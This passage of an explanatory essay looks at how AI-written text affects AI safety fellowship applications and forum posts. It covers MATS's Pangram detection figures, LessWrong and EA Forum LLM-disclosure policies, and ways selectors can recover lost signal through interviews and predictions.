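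In a debate about fear in effective altruism, one participant said people had mostly taken criticism well when it was private, about tactics, or not aimed at anyone in particular. The participant expected people to be more defensive about public attacks on particular people, organisations or values. An applicant who posts a careful objection to a funder's research priorities therefore probably takes a smaller risk than one who attacks its staff.

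### AI-written text in MATS applications

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, which scores text from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* counts a text as flagged if it scored at least 0.9. Of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse, 772 (37%) had at least one flagged answer. The share flagged varied widely between parts of the application.

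| Text | Number analysed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for top three choices | 1,977 | 21.8% |
| Writing sample 1 | 378 | 7.1% |
| Writing sample 2 | 307 | 11.7% |
| Empirical track, questions A and B | 516 and 1,072 | 38.0% and 33.4% |
| Policy and strategy track, questions A and B | 116 and 291 | 42.2% and 44.0% |
| Technical governance track, questions A and B | 111 and 236 | 51.4% and 50.8% |

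Applicants may have taken more care over writing samples, or sent texts they had written earlier for another purpose. Far fewer people had samples that Pangram could analyse, and they may have differed from the rest. MATS also doesn't say whether the samples were existing texts or set tasks, so the low figures are weak evidence that applicants write their forum posts themselves.

Pangram flagged the reasons that 430 applicants gave for their top three choices, and streams ranked 5.1% of those applicants. Streams ranked 9.7% of the 1,546 applicants whose reasons scored 0. At that rate, about 42 of the flagged applicants would have been ranked instead of about 22.

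In its overview of the selection process, MATS treats this gap as an implicit penalty for using AI. In its detailed analysis, MATS is more careful, saying that the data can't separate a penalty from a difference in quality. Flagged applicants had lower average composite scores (1.47 against 1.69). People with little research experience may be more likely to use a language model to answer a question, and a generic answer would deserve a low mark whoever wrote it. MATS doesn't say whether mentors, or the language model that did the earlier grading, saw the Pangram scores.

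The last stage is slightly more suggestive of a penalty. Among 765 empirical applicants at that stage, Pangram scores had almost no correlation with composite scores (−0.03), so lower composite scores can't explain much of any remaining gap. Streams still slightly favoured applicants with lower Pangram scores (AUC 0.552, 95% confidence interval 0.510 to 0.591, compared with 0.574 in the whole pool). Mentors may have disliked AI prose, or the flagged answers may have been vaguer in ways the composite missed. MATS could test which by showing mentors the same ideas written by an applicant and by a language model.

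Pangram's errors are too rare to account for most of the flags. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that other software had disguised. It was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% of human-written texts without losing accuracy. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 10 of the 1,977 explanations if people had written all of them, but it flagged about 430.

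A correct flag can still mislead selectors about what the applicant did. MATS warns that Pangram may flag people who wrote their own answers and then used ChatGPT or Grammarly to correct their English, especially if it isn't their first language. Jabarian and Imas note that grammar correction, which a selector might allow, can be hard to distinguish from other uses of AI. Their tests date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to detect.

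### Rules on AI-written posts

LessWrong tightened enforcement of its LLM policy in March 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put AI-written text in blocks labelled with the model's name. The rule also covers human text that a model has substantially revised, and AI text that a person has edited. It exempts light editing, code, and facts or arguments that the author found with AI help but put into their own words. The site automatically rejects posts whose text outside these blocks scores too high on its AI detector, and it now checks posts by established users as well as newcomers.

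The previous rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, asked established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, which comes to an hour for a 3,000-word post. They also banned the typical style of an AI assistant, but moderators admit they enforced that ban very unevenly among established users. One moderator compared a first LessWrong post to a job application. The old policy page still tells first-time writers not to submit any AI text, while the new policy says a newcomer's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists largely of AI blocks.

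LessWrong's moderators have the rule because they want a post to be testimony, meaning that readers can take it as a statement of what the author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the answer shouldn't be that a model added the sentence. A hiring manager who asks about a post in an interview needs the same assurance.

Neel Nanda, who selects MATS fellows, objected that the rule seemed to cover how he writes. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini write it up in his style, and edits the result. On his reading, he would have had to label several popular posts as AI-written. Moderators replied that the four posts he linked were fine and had all scored 0 on the detector. So a low score doesn't prove that an author worked without AI. When Nanda suggested letting authors vouch for their text, a moderator replied that many people, including some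 with high karma, misjudge whether they stand behind what a model wrote.

Another author's experience supports the moderator. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor!*, this author said they were two-thirds of the way through a long series, using Claude to clean up their dictation, and saw no loss of quality. They later found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" for other readers and replaced almost every sentence by hand. They mostly blamed the dictation for leaving too much unexplained.

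The EA Forum labels AI text instead of rejecting it. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) first asked authors to disclose AI use, but some disclosed trivial help while others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely touched. Since July 2026 the forum has scanned every new post with Pangram and labelled those that score high enough as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Employers who open a post will see its label, which authors can check before publishing and dispute afterwards.

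The forum doesn't label comments. Tremlett and Francis say moderators would ban someone who fed popular posts into a language model to produce thoughtful replies and build a reputation. They give this as an example of misuse but don't say how often it happens.

Selection bodies have different rules on AI use in applications, sometimes within one organisation. The MATS fellowship normally forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of their application. The MATS Residency, a separate programme for longer research projects, allows AI use if applicants disclose it. Applicants are not rejected for disclosing AI use, but reviewers consider it when judging how far the application reflects the applicant's own thinking. The Residency also requires two references and a sample of the applicant's best or most relevant work, such as a paper, technical report or code repository.

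Anthropic used to ask people not to use AI assistants when applying for jobs because, according to Gizmodo, it wanted to assess their "non-AI-assisted communication skills". It relaxed the rule in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and now lets applicants refine their own first drafts with AI. It still forbids AI help in live interviews unless it says otherwise, because it wants to see how candidates think through problems in real time.

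### What cheap text does to the value of a post

Language models make a good-looking post much less informative if they help weak researchers more than strong ones. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 20 are strong researchers. Without AI, 60% of the strong applicants and 10% of the others can produce a good post, so 12 strong applicants and 8 others have one, and the author of a good post has a 60% chance of being strong. If AI raises those shares to 80% and 60%, 16 strong applicants and 48 others have one, and the chance falls to 25%, compared with 20% for an applicant picked at random. The freelance programming market lost a written signal in much the same way.

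AI also lets applicants who think well but write English slowly produce a clear post in far less time. Writing speed in English has little to do with research ability, so AI editing may help selectors who want to find these applicants, even though it makes polished prose a worse guide to everyone else's ability.

Rules about AI prose can't restore all of the lost information about authors' abilities, because they cover the wording of a post and not the research behind it. A LessWrong moderator was sure that language models had done much of the work behind one researcher's recent experiments, and didn't object. An author can therefore follow the rules and still publish a post that reveals little about what they could do alone. This may not matter for many jobs, since the employer will expect them to use AI.

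Selectors can recover much of the information by asking authors about their posts. In the example above, suppose 80% of the strong authors and 20% of the others can answer a hard question about their own post. About 13 strong authors and 10 others would pass, which would raise the selector's confidence from 25% to 57%. This only works if the author can't pass the question to a model, so a live conversation is better than an exchange of comments, where the author may have hours to prepare each reply. A long comment thread with a specialist is still useful because it gives an interviewer specific points to ask about.

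Several programmes already rely on more than written answers. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* has a written application and a 20-minute reasoning test, then a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. MATS gives some empirical applicants a coding assessment that takes three to five hours. Such tests become more important as AI makes essays easier to write, but they are not necessarily a response to AI. Employers used them long before it could write a convincing essay.

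Old posts have gained some value as evidence that the author can write and reason without AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nobody could have used it for earlier posts. But those posts are now at least four years old and may be weak evidence of the author's present ability. Newcomers don't have any, so a selector who insisted on them would favour established people. Similarly, one LessWrong moderator trusts AI-assisted writing mainly from people who have written several posts with more than 100 karma, or who obviously could.

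A newcomer can still build a useful dated record by publishing predictions. If someone posts the expected result of an experiment before running it, or forecasts how a new safety method will perform, readers can later compare the prediction with what happened. The author may have used AI to make the prediction, but even with that help could not have known the result in advance.
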